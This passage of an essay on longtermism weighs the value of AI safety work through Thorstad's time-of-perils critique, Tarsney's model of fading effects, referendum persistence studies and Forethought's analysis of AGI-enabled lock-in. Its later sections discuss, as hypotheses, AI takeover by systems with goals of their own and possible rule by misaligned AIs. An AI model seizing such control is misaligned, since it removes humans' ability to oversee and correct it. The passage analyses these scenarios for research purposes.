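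Unlike the other two corrections, this one applies even if the time of perils hypothesis is true. But it extrapolates present habits over many centuries. Groups with high fertility might come to make up most of the population, or technology might make raising children much easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, that children only partly inherit their parents' views on family size, and that washing machines and shorter working hours didn't stop the decline. These are good reasons to doubt that the population will recover soon, but weaker reasons to be almost certain that it never will. Even a 1 per cent chance of 10¹⁴ future lives is worth a trillion lives in expectation. Thorstad also accepts that digital minds could behave differently, since designers could make them want to expand.

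Population dynamics matter even if humanity spreads through space. In a model by Christian Tarsney, settlers leave Earth in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and reducing extinction risk does more good than work on global health as long as the risk of extinction is below about 1.3 per cent per century. If each new colony needs a thousand years to grow before it sends out settlers of its own, as Thorstad assumes, the threshold falls to about 0.15 per cent.

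### Reasons to expect a time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who named the hypothesis, thought that technology had given humanity the power to destroy itself before it was wise enough to handle that power. Those who survive might become wiser, and therefore safer. Ord develops the idea by treating humanity as a single agent that is still young and could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. *High risk, low reward* objects that nobody has explained how such virtues would reduce risk by a factor of thousands. Unity, for example, would make governments count deaths in other countries as well as their own. But a country with 5 per cent of the world's people would then have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, and China and India, with over 15 per cent each, less than seven times as much. Impatient voters might also reject a more patient system of government.

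Thorstad considers an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner one of the best for the hypothesis. As societies get richer, people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose from extinction, so it makes sense for them to spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption raises existential risk and spending on safety lowers it. Under a range of assumptions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero.

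Thorstad has two main doubts about the model. First, its danger comes from consumption, but the risks that worry pessimists most, such as engineered pandemics and AI, come from new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. Second, the model assumes society spends the ideal amount on safety, but each country has a reason to leave the cost to others, and pessimists themselves complain that the world spends far too little.

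Space settlement is a third possible route to safety, because one disaster is unlikely to destroy many separate worlds. It would work well against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000, out of an overall risk of one in six. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could survive a superintelligent machine that had taken over Earth, or a pathogen that its makers could send to them. The distances between stars might protect settlers, but settling many star systems would take millennia, and the danger has to end sooner than that.

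The argument most relevant to Adam is that AI itself could end the danger. An advanced AI that did what people intended might detect and stop threats far better than any police force can, or help put civilisation under a single authority that manages the risks. *High risk, low reward* sets this possibility aside in a footnote as too complicated to settle in one paper. This is a large gap if the paper is used to argue against AI safety work, because many people in the field expect AI to create the greatest danger and then reduce the others.

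### Is a small chance of safety enough?

The most important reply to Thorstad accepts much of what he says about these arguments. In *X-risk agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell recommends spreading one's confidence over many models of the future instead of choosing one. He doesn't think either space settlement or protective AI is especially likely, but he thinks each deserves more than a negligible probability. Elsewhere he argues that a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar case.

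Even a small chance that the risk will fall later can account for most of the value of reducing it now. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that the risk will stay at 20 per cent per century forever, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it will fall to 0.01 per cent after this century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 200, or about 2.1 centuries. That is about a hundredth of what it would be worth if the fall were certain, but 21 times what it would be worth if the risk were sure to stay at 20 per cent. The possible fall contributes less than the constant-risk case only if its probability is below about one in 2,000.

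It therefore isn't enough to show that the time of perils hypothesis is unlikely. In an earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad called the hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that pessimism may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. Chappell rightly objects that the expected value of reducing risk remains high even if the hypothesis is probably false, though Thorstad has since explained that he leaves readers to choose their own probabilities.

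Thorstad answers more fully in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism. He argues that a probability of 1 per cent needs evidence just as any other probability does. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as his "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that produce the largest values combine four strong claims: that risk is now 10 to 20 per cent per century, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will then stay low for a million or even a billion years. Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability anywhere near 1 per cent.

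David Mathers, commenting on the post, gives good reasons to treat the two hypotheses differently. The time of carols is much more specific. Longtermists have also argued at length that risk is high now, so that part of the combination isn't a guess. And people generally want humanity to survive, which gives them a lasting motive to reduce risk, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols. Humanity's past provides another reason, because the species has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so the risk must have been low for most of that time. Someone who believes that it has recently become very high already accepts one large change, and a second change back to safety isn't so strange. But that second change isn't assured, because the technologies that raised the risk will still exist.

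The fall in risk also doesn't have to be as extreme as in Thorstad's list. If the risk drops from 20 per cent to 1 per cent after this century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth two centuries, twenty times its value under constant risk. It seems reasonable to give some substantial and lasting fall a probability of at least 1 per cent, though neither side can measure that probability.

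A modest probability can make reducing today's risk very valuable only if it is the probability of high risk now followed by low risk later. Suppose someone gives even odds to a constant risk of 20 per cent per century and a constant risk of 0.01 per cent. The future then has a very high expected value, but a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth only 0.1 centuries in either case. A calculation that combined the level of danger from the first case with the length of the future from the second would greatly overstate the value of that cut.

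Reflective Altruism also points out that each use of this reply lowers the expected value further. A person who gives a 1 per cent chance to a time of perils, 1 per cent to a huge population and 1 per cent to the necessary moral theory has reduced the expected value by a factor of a million, if the three are independent. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, AI safety does 40 trillion times as much good as bed nets, so it would still do 40 million times as much after this reduction. On their restricted estimate the ratio is only 4,000, so bed nets would do more good.

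### Justifying AI work by the risk of doom

The constant-risk model uses a single number, r, for both the danger humanity faces now and the danger it will face later. But a higher risk from AI this century makes AI work more valuable, because there are more catastrophes to prevent, while a higher risk afterwards makes it less valuable, because each prevention is worth less.

To see the size of each effect, suppose that there are 10 billion lives per century and, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, that $1 billion averts 1 per cent of AI catastrophes. For comparison, bed nets save 0.025 lives per $100.

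| AI risk this century | Total risk in each later century | Lives saved per $100 of AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 20% | 5 |
| 10% | 1% | 100 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 10,000 |

The top row matches Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, in which Adam's career in AI safety is worth 400,000 lives and his career as an economist is worth 10,000. If the risk from AI is 10 per cent but humanity faces a 20 per cent risk in every later century, the AI career is worth 20,000 lives. That is only twice the value of the economist's career, and the numbers are far too rough to support such a small difference. If the risk in every later century is 0.01 per cent, the AI career is worth 40 million lives.

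Someone who cites a high chance of doom as the reason to work on AI also needs to argue that AI is a danger humanity has to get through only once, and that the world will be much safer afterwards than it is now. A person who expects each century to bring another technology as dangerous as AI can't also count on millions of years of future lives.

That person may still have a good reason to work on AI. In the row with a 10 per cent risk from AI and a 20 per cent risk in each later century, one of the five lives saved per $100 is in this century, and that alone is 40 times what the same money achieves through nets. This comparison hardly depends on the far future, but it depends heavily on the unsupported assumption about what $1 billion can do.

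## Do the effects of present actions last or fade?

In the calculations so far, averting a catastrophe this century does good for as long as humanity then survives. But the effects of many actions shrink over time, until the world is much as it would have been anyway. Greaves and MacAskill discuss a general version of this objection, the washing-out hypothesis, which holds that the expected effects of any action fade so fast that what happens in the far future makes no difference to which option is better. If that is true of Adam's options, he can compare them by their effects over the next few decades or centuries, however large the future is.

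G. E. Moore gave an early version of the objection in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He thought people know too little about causes to compare the results of two actions beyond a fairly short period, and that no rational person would rely on a forecast for more than a few centuries ahead.

### Actual and predictable effects

The actual effects of an action needn't fade, and often they grow. Suppose a driver stops to let a man cross the road, and the man gets home a few seconds earlier than he otherwise would have. That can change which child he and his partner conceive, and therefore who their descendants are. After a few thousand years, nearly everyone alive might be someone who would not have existed if the driver had kept going. But the driver has no reason to expect these people to be happier than the ones they replaced, so stopping has no far-future effect in expectation.

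Moore's version, which is about predictable effects, is the one that threatens the long-term value thesis. Tarsney (2020), in an early version of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, adds that the effects also have to matter. Someone who points a laser into the night sky can predict that in a billion years some light will be crossing a region of space where it otherwise wouldn't be, but nobody will be better off. Tarsney's more formal statement of the objection covers any state of the world that is much better than its absence, and any two options open to someone today. The options may differ in how probable they make that state at a given time. According to the objection, this difference shrinks at later times, fast enough that most of the difference in expected value between the options lies in the near future.

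Unpredictability alone doesn't make expected effects fade. The later version of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) gives an example in which the quality of a society's values drifts at random, as likely to improve as to get worse in each period. Raising it by one step today then raises its expected level by one step at every later date, even though nobody can predict the level itself. Expected effects fade when something pulls the world back to where it would have been without the action. For example, opponents might reverse a reform, or somebody else might have achieved it a few years later.

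### States that persist

Greaves and MacAskill can accept that the expected effects of most actions fade, because they need only some exceptions. They find exceptions in persistent states, which are conditions of the world that are expected to last extremely long once entered. If the world could soon enter either of two such states, one much better than the other, then an action that changes the probability of entering the better one has an expected effect that lasts as long as the states do. Extinction is the standard example, since an extinct species does not come back.

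Tarsney breaks this kind of strategy into four conditions:

1. Importance: the world is significantly better, in expectation, when it is in the good state than when it isn't.
2. Tractability: people can significantly raise the probability of the good state at some future time.
3. Persistence: once the world is in the good state, it tends to stay there.
4. Complement persistence: if the world isn't in the good state, it tends to stay out of it.

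The fourth condition is easy to forget. A constitutional right that lasts for a thousand years makes only ten years' difference if the country would otherwise have adopted it a decade later.

Tarsney thinks a sceptic should focus on the last two conditions. Doubts that well-meaning people can change much at all apply as much to poverty relief as to AI safety work. But doubts about how long changes last count specifically against work for the far future, and they can reduce its estimated value by many orders of magnitude.

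The effects of our actions might fade because we lack the power to make lasting changes or because we lack the knowledge to do so. Tarsney finds it hard to believe that power is the problem. An ordinary person who knew the exact chances of every result of every available action could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. If our influence does fade, it is probably because we can't tell which changes would last or how to make them last.

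### Tarsney's model

To see how much effects can fade before the case for the far future fails, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is public health work in poorer countries, which on GiveWell's figures is worth about 10,000 years of healthy life, the amount he uses as his unit of value. The other is work to reduce existential risk, such as research on pandemics caused by new pathogens. The good state in this example is the existence of an intelligent civilisation somewhere in the part of the universe reachable from Earth.

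The model works as follows.

1. The far future begins in the year 3022, a thousand years after the paper. The $1 million raises the probability that the world is in the good state at that date by a small amount, p.
2. While the difference lasts, it is worth v(t) per year, where t is the number of years since 3022.
3. Outside events can cancel the difference, and they happen at an average rate of r per year. A later war might destroy the civilisation that the money had saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived until 3022.
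4. The probability that no such event has happened by time t is e^(−rt). If r is 0.001, for example, an effect has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and a 0.005 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand.

The expected value of the risk-reduction work is therefore

p × ∫₀ᵀ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

where T is the last date at which life is possible. The integral adds up the value of every year from 3022 to T, and counts each year in proportion to the chance that the effect has survived until then. The effect is the same as that of discounting the future at a rate of r, although Tarsney gives equal weight to welfare whenever it occurs.

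He chooses most of his inputs to be unfavourable to longtermism. For p, he supposes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for the next thousand years, its chance of surviving that long would rise by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours of work available in that time, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion.

### If humanity stays on Earth

In the steady-state version of the model, humanity never settles other stars, and v is constant. Tarsney sets it at 6 billion healthy years of life per year, roughly what the world produces now, which is 600,000 of his units. Life ends after 500 million years, when the Sun may have become too hot for it. The integral then has a simple solution:

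p × v × (1 − e^(−rT))/r

Unless r is extremely small, this is very close to p × v/r. The two options break even when r is about 0.000000012 per year, so a difference made today would have to last more than 80 million years on average. That is a demanding condition. Tarsney notes that the annual chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth might by itself exceed this value of r. Even if the effect never faded, reducing existential risk would be worth only six times as much as public health.

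This result depends heavily on p being tiny. When Tarsney instead tries p = 10⁻¹⁰ and a future civilisation a hundred times as valuable as the present one, the break-even rate rises to about 0.006 per year. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI give the same rate without that increase in value. On their figures, $1 million lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10⁻⁸, 500,000 times Tarsney's original p. If humanity then gets through the other dangers of the next thousand years, the effect has to last only about 170 more years, on average, for AI safety to match public health. In the steady-state version, how much the money lowers the risk can therefore matter more than how long the effect lasts.

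Persistence still matters in Thorstad's example of a constant 20 per cent risk per century. In that case r is at least 0.0022 per year, and a civilisation saved this century has only about a 13 per cent chance of reaching 3022. Even with Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI, the benefits after 3022 are worth only about a third as much as the public health work.

### If humanity settles other stars

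In the cubic-growth version, settlers leave Earth in 3022 at a tenth of the speed of light, and the number of stars they reach grows at first with the cube of time. Growth slows once they have filled the Milky Way, because stars are much rarer beyond it. Tarsney assumes each star supports 300 million people on average and that the last stars burn out after 10¹⁴ years.

The break-even rate is now about 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3 per cent per century, which is more than 10,000 times higher than in the steady-state version. An effect that lasts about 7,400 years on average is enough to break even. Thorstad's longer settlement times would lower this limit on the rate. At the break-even rate, the effect's expected benefit per year peaks about 22,000 years after 3022, when it has only a 5 per cent chance of having survived but could benefit about a million settled stars.

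The following results from Tarsney give the value of $1 million spent on existential risk as a multiple of the value of the same sum spent on public health.

| Cancelling events per year (r) | Average time until one happens | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
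| 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 0.00000001 | 100 million years | 1.2 | 4.4 trillion |

If humanity stays on Earth, an effect that lasts ten times as long is worth ten times as much. If humanity settles the stars, that tenfold increase in duration can make the effect worth 10,000 times as much, because later years are much more valuable than earlier ones. But even a very large result doesn't depend on looking billions of years ahead. If an event that cancels the effect happens on average once every 100,000 years, nearly all the value arrives within the next one or two million years.

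Tarsney is reasonably confident that r is below 0.01 per year. He sees no clear reason to rule out rates close to zero, and leaves readers to decide which part of the range is most plausible.

### When nobody knows the rate

Someone who is unsure about r should average the chances of survival at each possible rate, not the rates themselves. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent per year. An effect then has about a 45 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, because it would probably last that long at the lower rate. Using the average rate, about 0.5 per cent, would give a chance of only 0.6 per cent. The longer an effect has already survived, the more likely it is that the rate is low, so the effective rate of fading falls over time.

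Tarsney shows that even a small chance of slow fading can make reducing existential risk worth more than public health. He assumes a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the fading rate r is 0.000001 or lower. Otherwise he assumes a rate of 0.001, at which the far-future benefits are negligible. Reducing existential risk is then worth at least 47 times as much as public health, because a one-in-a-million chance of a benefit 47 million times as large gives an expected benefit 47 times as large. Adding small chances of much faster travel and of vast populations of conscious software around each star raises the figure above 160 billion.

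Averaging helps much less if humanity stays on Earth. With Tarsney's p, the best possible result is only six times as good as public health, so reducing existential risk matches public health only for someone who thinks there is at least a one-in-six chance that the effects hardly fade. This reply to the objection therefore depends on humanity settling space, or on money reducing existential risk by much more than Tarsney assumes. He concludes that longtermism probably survives the objection if one maximises expected value, but he is uneasy about relying on such small probabilities of such large benefits.

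### Effects that seem to last for centuries

Historical research might narrow the range of plausible rates. Economists have published many studies that claim to find effects lasting for centuries. In one of the best known, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared German towns that attacked their Jewish residents during the fourteenth-century Black Death with towns that didn't. They found more antisemitism in the first group almost 600 years later, before and during Nazi rule. If they are right, a local attitude survived the Reformation, several wars and the industrial revolution.

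Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argues that the statistics behind such findings are often unreliable because neighbouring places tend to resemble each other. On a map where height represents income, rich regions form hills and poor ones form valleys. A map of something unrelated, such as medieval heresy trials, also has broad hills and valleys, and some of them will line up with those on the first map by chance. A researcher who treats every town as separate evidence can mistake the chance overlap of a few regions for an overwhelming pattern.

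Kelly tested this by generating pairs of unrelated variables that varied smoothly across a map, then checking how often a standard analysis found a link between them. The usual measure is the t statistic, an estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty, which should exceed about 2 by chance only 5 per cent of the time. When the resemblance between places extended over about a third of the map's width, nearly half of the pairs exceeded 2. When he used the locations of German towns between the wars and a resemblance that extended over about 300 kilometres, almost a quarter exceeded 5. Only about a quarter of the 27 published studies he examined held up.

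Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, developed a stricter method and applied it to 30 studies. They controlled for broad geographical trends and calculated uncertainty from a handful of large regions instead of many individual places. Only two results, from studies of the Inquisition and of folklore, remained significant at the 5 per cent level. The German result came close, with its p-value (the probability of finding a pattern at least that strong if there were no real effect) rising from 0.012 to 0.07.

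Conley and Kelly don't claim to have disproved any individual study. A weak result may mean there is no effect, or there are too few independent regions to measure one. They conclude that history's legacies could be overwhelming or trivial, and that the available data aren't enough to tell which. The finding about German towns is therefore suggestive, but it gives little basis for estimating how fast social effects fade.

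Even a firmly established legacy would only partly support longtermism. Nobody who took part in a fourteenth-century massacre was trying to influence the politics of the 1920s or could have foreseen doing so. The legacy would show that some effects last, but Adam needs lasting effects that he can predict. Published studies probably also overstate how common persistence is, because a striking link across six centuries is easier to publish than the absence of one.

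### Close referendums

Referendums avoid much of this difficulty because they allow something closer to an experiment. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced what happened to more than 800 US state policies that voters had accepted or rejected since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. A measure that wins 50.5 per cent of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.5 per cent, so if their later histories differ, the likely reason is that one passed and the other didn't.

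Freitas-Groff estimates that winning a close vote raises the chance that a policy is in force a century later by about 40 percentage points, from just under 40 per cent to just under 80 per cent. Organisations that estimate the value of political campaigns have often assumed that a victory brings a policy forward by only about five years. On his estimates, that figure is too low by more than a factor of ten.

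In Tarsney's terms, both persistence and complement persistence are high here, though complement persistence is weaker. About a fifth of the successful policies are no longer in force after a century, while nearly two-fifths of the failed ones have become law, most of them within the first few decades. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023), a narrower study of local votes on land conservation, also found a readiness to try again. Places where a proposal narrowly failed went on to hold about 0.5 more such referendums.

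Freitas-Groff thinks policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them after the vote. He finds no evidence that voters change their minds in response to a policy, or that policies build their own support. Passing a policy has a less persistent effect where he would expect interest to grow after the vote. The finding that policies last is therefore less encouraging for AI policy, which is likely to attract more attention as the technology advances.

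There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the estimate to AI. Close votes are a special case, and for proposals with more than 55 per cent support the effect after a century is about a quarter smaller, because popular measures are more likely to pass eventually. In the US Congress, failed proposals often return in a weaker form. A law can also remain in force after it has stopped being useful. For example, a safety rule might outlast the kind of AI system it was written for.

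### How well have long-range forecasts done?

Someone who wants to make a lasting difference also has to foresee it, and the record of forecasting is poor. Most of the evidence Tarsney reviews covers only years or decades. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political and economic predictions became less accurate the further ahead they looked, approaching chance after about five years. In a 2013 study of technology forecasts, Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term forecasts succeeded less often than random guesses would.

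These findings are weaker than they sound. Tetlock's experts still did significantly better than chance at five years. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, found that many were vague, lacked probabilities, and were hard to grade for difficulty. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts looking more than a century ahead, so accuracy has not been measured directly on the timescales that matter to longtermists. He adds that history has few examples of anyone successfully predicting events even a few centuries away, although the founders of some family fortunes may have foreseen how their investments would affect distant heirs.

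Forecasting events is also harder than what longtermists need to do. A person may have no idea what governments or religions will exist in the year 3000 and still know that there will be none if humanity dies out before then. The case for preventing extinction requires predicting only this one difference, and biology supports that prediction better than political science could. But work to improve institutions or values depends on the kind of social prediction that people have done badly. Whether the change would be for the better is a separate question for both kinds of work.

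### From centuries to millions of years

The referendum data cover about a century, but Tarsney's model requires a rate that applies for thousands or millions of years. If the 40-point difference kept shrinking at the first century's average rate, about 0.9 per cent per year, it would fall to one-hundredth of a percentage point after a thousand years. That rate is nearly 70 times the break-even rate for a humanity that settles the stars. But Freitas-Groff finds that fading slows after the first few decades, so a constant rate is probably too pessimistic, though nobody has the data to say by how much.

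A century is too short to establish the lowest rates at which policies might lose their effects. If researchers followed 800 independent policies for a century and none lost its effect, they could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about one in 27,000 per year. That bound would be low enough for Tarsney's cubic-growth version but still about 3,000 times too high for his steady-state version. The researchers would also have to assume that the rate would stay the same for a million years.

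Humanity's survival has a longer record, but that record is little help in assessing dangers that people have created in the last hundred years. Tarsney thinks that if humanity died out, a replacement civilisation would probably appear no more than once in a million years. Extinction is therefore much more likely to last than any law or custom. Tarsney infers that reducing existential risk may be worth more than reforming institutions or changing social values, whose effects are easier to undo or to achieve later.

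Tarsney's model also includes the danger that civilisation persists but does not stay good. If it moved back and forth between good and terrible conditions, preserving it might be worth very little in expectation. Tarsney doubts that the good and the bad would cancel so exactly, but he thinks the possibility deserves study. AI could also change how often conditions shift, if it let whoever controlled it make a set of institutions or values permanent.

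Adam needs to distinguish how long his contribution lasts from how long its consequences last. If he finds a safety technique two years before somebody else would have, his contribution lasts only two years. But if there was a one-in-100,000 chance in each of those years of an accident that would have caused human extinction, and the technique would have prevented it, he has reduced the risk of extinction by one in 50,000. Similarly, a law that is repealed after 20 years can affect the very long run if it is in force when the world might otherwise have entered an irreversible state.

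## Could advanced AI fix the course of the future?

The permanence of extinction supports AI work less than one might expect, because another civilisation could replace humanity, as Tarsney's model allows. William MacAskill estimates the odds of this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research centre that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at about 50 per cent. These figures imply at most about a one-in-four chance that no civilisation would replace humanity, so preventing extinction would mostly change which civilisation lives here.

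AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own permanently take control from humans, would probably still leave a civilisation, run by AIs. Someone who wants to prevent takeover for the sake of the far future has to believe that this civilisation would be worse than a human one, and would stay worse. People who think that only extinction has lasting effects say nobody can make that kind of prediction. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that, by their reasoning, the far future gives no reason to work on AI alignment.

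The case for Adam's AI career therefore needs an argument that a civilisation's character can last, as well as its existence. So far, nearly everything about how people live has kept changing. MacAskill replies that it could still settle, as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then stops in one slot. He thinks advanced AI could remove the main causes of change.

### What lock-in means

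Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the most detailed account in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they take to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. On their definition, a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a given time if two things are true:

1. Before that time, it is notably uncertain how the feature will turn out in the long run.
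2. After that time, far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability.

Extinction fits this definition. So would a wave of space settlement in which independent groups left in different directions and could never again act together. Toby Ord had defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation are almost impossible to change. The two definitions differ on a dictator who could reform the regime on any day but never will. Ord's seems to exclude this case because the dictator is able to make the change, while Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's includes it because their definition depends on how likely the change is.

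A society can also keep changing after a lock-in. Suppose either the United States or China could come to dominate the world after AGI. The dominant country's system of government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, but which outcomes were likely might still depend on which country had come to dominate.

### How an AI could enforce a constitution

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to keep an institution loyal to almost any set of values for millions of years. They say much less about how likely anyone is to try. Suppose one government, company or alliance becomes far more powerful than all others and wants to make its constitution permanent. In MacAskill's retelling, it would take four steps:

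1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Store copies of that AGI in many places.
3. Reload the original from time to time, to check that later systems still have the same goal.
4. Give the AGI control of enforcement, for example by building every military and police system to obey the constitution.

The first step, storing a mind, improves on a written text because people could ask the mind new questions. Nobody can ask the Bible's authors what they think of a new technology. The designers would also face an easier problem than alignment researchers usually do, because human-level AI would be enough. And a dominant power could ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive, which would leave time to study them closely.

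The second step relies on error correction. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of an error falls to about three in a million, and with five copies it falls to about one in 100 million. Keeping copies on several continents protects the data from local disasters. The largest asteroid impacts and eruptions threaten humanity mainly because dust would block the sunlight that crops need, but AI systems could run on nuclear power.

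Perfect storage doesn't stop an AI's goals from changing as it learns about the world, so the third step is necessary. MacAskill compares this step to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they had meant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that in a hard case, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original, give them the facts in different orders, and let them discuss the answer. It could also reset its working systems often. If some argument kept changing the AIs' minds, a very cautious institution could keep them from hearing it, or even halt philosophy and technology altogether.

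Control of enforcement matters because earlier rulers depended on soldiers and officials who could desert them. An institution with loyal AIs wouldn't depend on such people, and it could afford to watch everyone. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and the price was likely to fall a lot. Finnveden and his co-authors doubt that this much surveillance would be needed. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or rival armies, or from leaving for space without permission.

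They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution that gave up all progress could achieve it. Over trillions of years, they think the most likely disruption is an encounter with aliens. Stability may not require a single dominant power. One country could achieve it within its own borders, and MacAskill thinks two rivals could sign a treaty enforced by AIs on both sides, if each could verify what the other's AIs were built to do.

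### Other ways to make power or values last

MacAskill adds several other mechanisms, most of which assume that AGI leads to very rapid technological progress. One is an unlimited lifespan. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the army and the police with versions of himself. But death may matter less than this example suggests. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would hold power for only about four years longer if people didn't age, apparently because most dictators lose power in some other way first.

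Rulers who did die could still choose their successors' values. Most future beings will probably be AIs, whose preferences their designers can choose, and parents might one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed to approve of the regime. Even without a dictator, a society that designed its children to agree with it could lose a source of moral progress, if moral views improve partly because each generation questions its parents.

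People might also modify themselves. A religious zealot could choose to become so certain of a doctrine that no evidence could change his mind. He could also choose to obey a teacher and to go on wanting to obey, so that he would resist any change to that preference.

Other developments would make a ruler's plans less likely to be upset. New technologies have often disrupted old orders, but that would end at technological maturity, when society has discovered essentially everything it can. If power became concentrated in one state or person, competition between countries would stop forcing change. MacAskill expects such concentration to be especially dangerous, since people who seize absolute power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic.

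Even without a single ruler, borders in space might become permanent. The distances between stars could make star systems very hard to attack, so the balance of power might be defence-dominant, meaning that territory is much easier to hold than to conquer. Whoever claimed a star system first might then keep it indefinitely. The race to claim them could begin soon after rapid progress in AI because, by MacAskill's estimate, minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

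A regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. Suppose a world government can probably stay in power for 10 years, and uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen of these periods add up to more than a million years. If the government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, it has about a 17 per cent chance of surviving them all. With a 99 per cent chance for each, that rises to about 84 per cent. But a government with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each decade would have practically no chance of lasting a million years. The mechanism works only if the regime's hold on power keeps getting stronger, and this has rarely happened with past regimes that looked secure for a decade.

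### How much could this century settle?

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. The expected variance falls by a third if this century has a one-in-three chance of settling which it will be and otherwise leaves the odds even. It also falls by a third if this century is certain to shift the odds from 50:50 to about 79:21, in one direction or the other.

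The figure is his judgement, not the result of a calculation, and it rests on the mechanisms above and a few beliefs about AI. As a rough indicator of when AGI will arrive, he cites forecasts on the website Metaculus, which put the chance of AGI at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. He also thinks AGI will more likely than not bring explosive technological and industrial growth. A small lead could then become a decisive one, and the leaders would have strong reasons to protect it. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes the more modest judgement that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

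The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of AGI this century, a 60 per cent chance that it then makes lasting control possible before 2100, and a 60 per cent chance that somebody uses it successfully. The chance of lock-in is then about 32 per cent. Lowering both 60 per cent figures to 30 per cent reduces it to about 8 per cent. No existing evidence rules out either set of numbers.

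But even 8 per cent is far above the 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, so the case for AI work doesn't depend on the full third. It depends more on whether extra work can change which outcome becomes permanent. The variance would fall just as far if a race between great powers, which no researcher could influence, decided the outcome.

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, called lock-in a weak point of his case in *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* has since argued in detail that lock-in is feasible, but how likely it is remains a matter of judgement.

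### What could prevent or undo a lock-in

The scheme assumes that people can make an AGI pursue the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. If people fail, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the likely result is rule by misaligned AIs rather than a return to ordinary politics. They leave open whether such a regime would be stable. This is a gap in the long-run case for alignment work, because AIs whose goals kept drifting, or that fought one another, might not lock in any particular kind of future.

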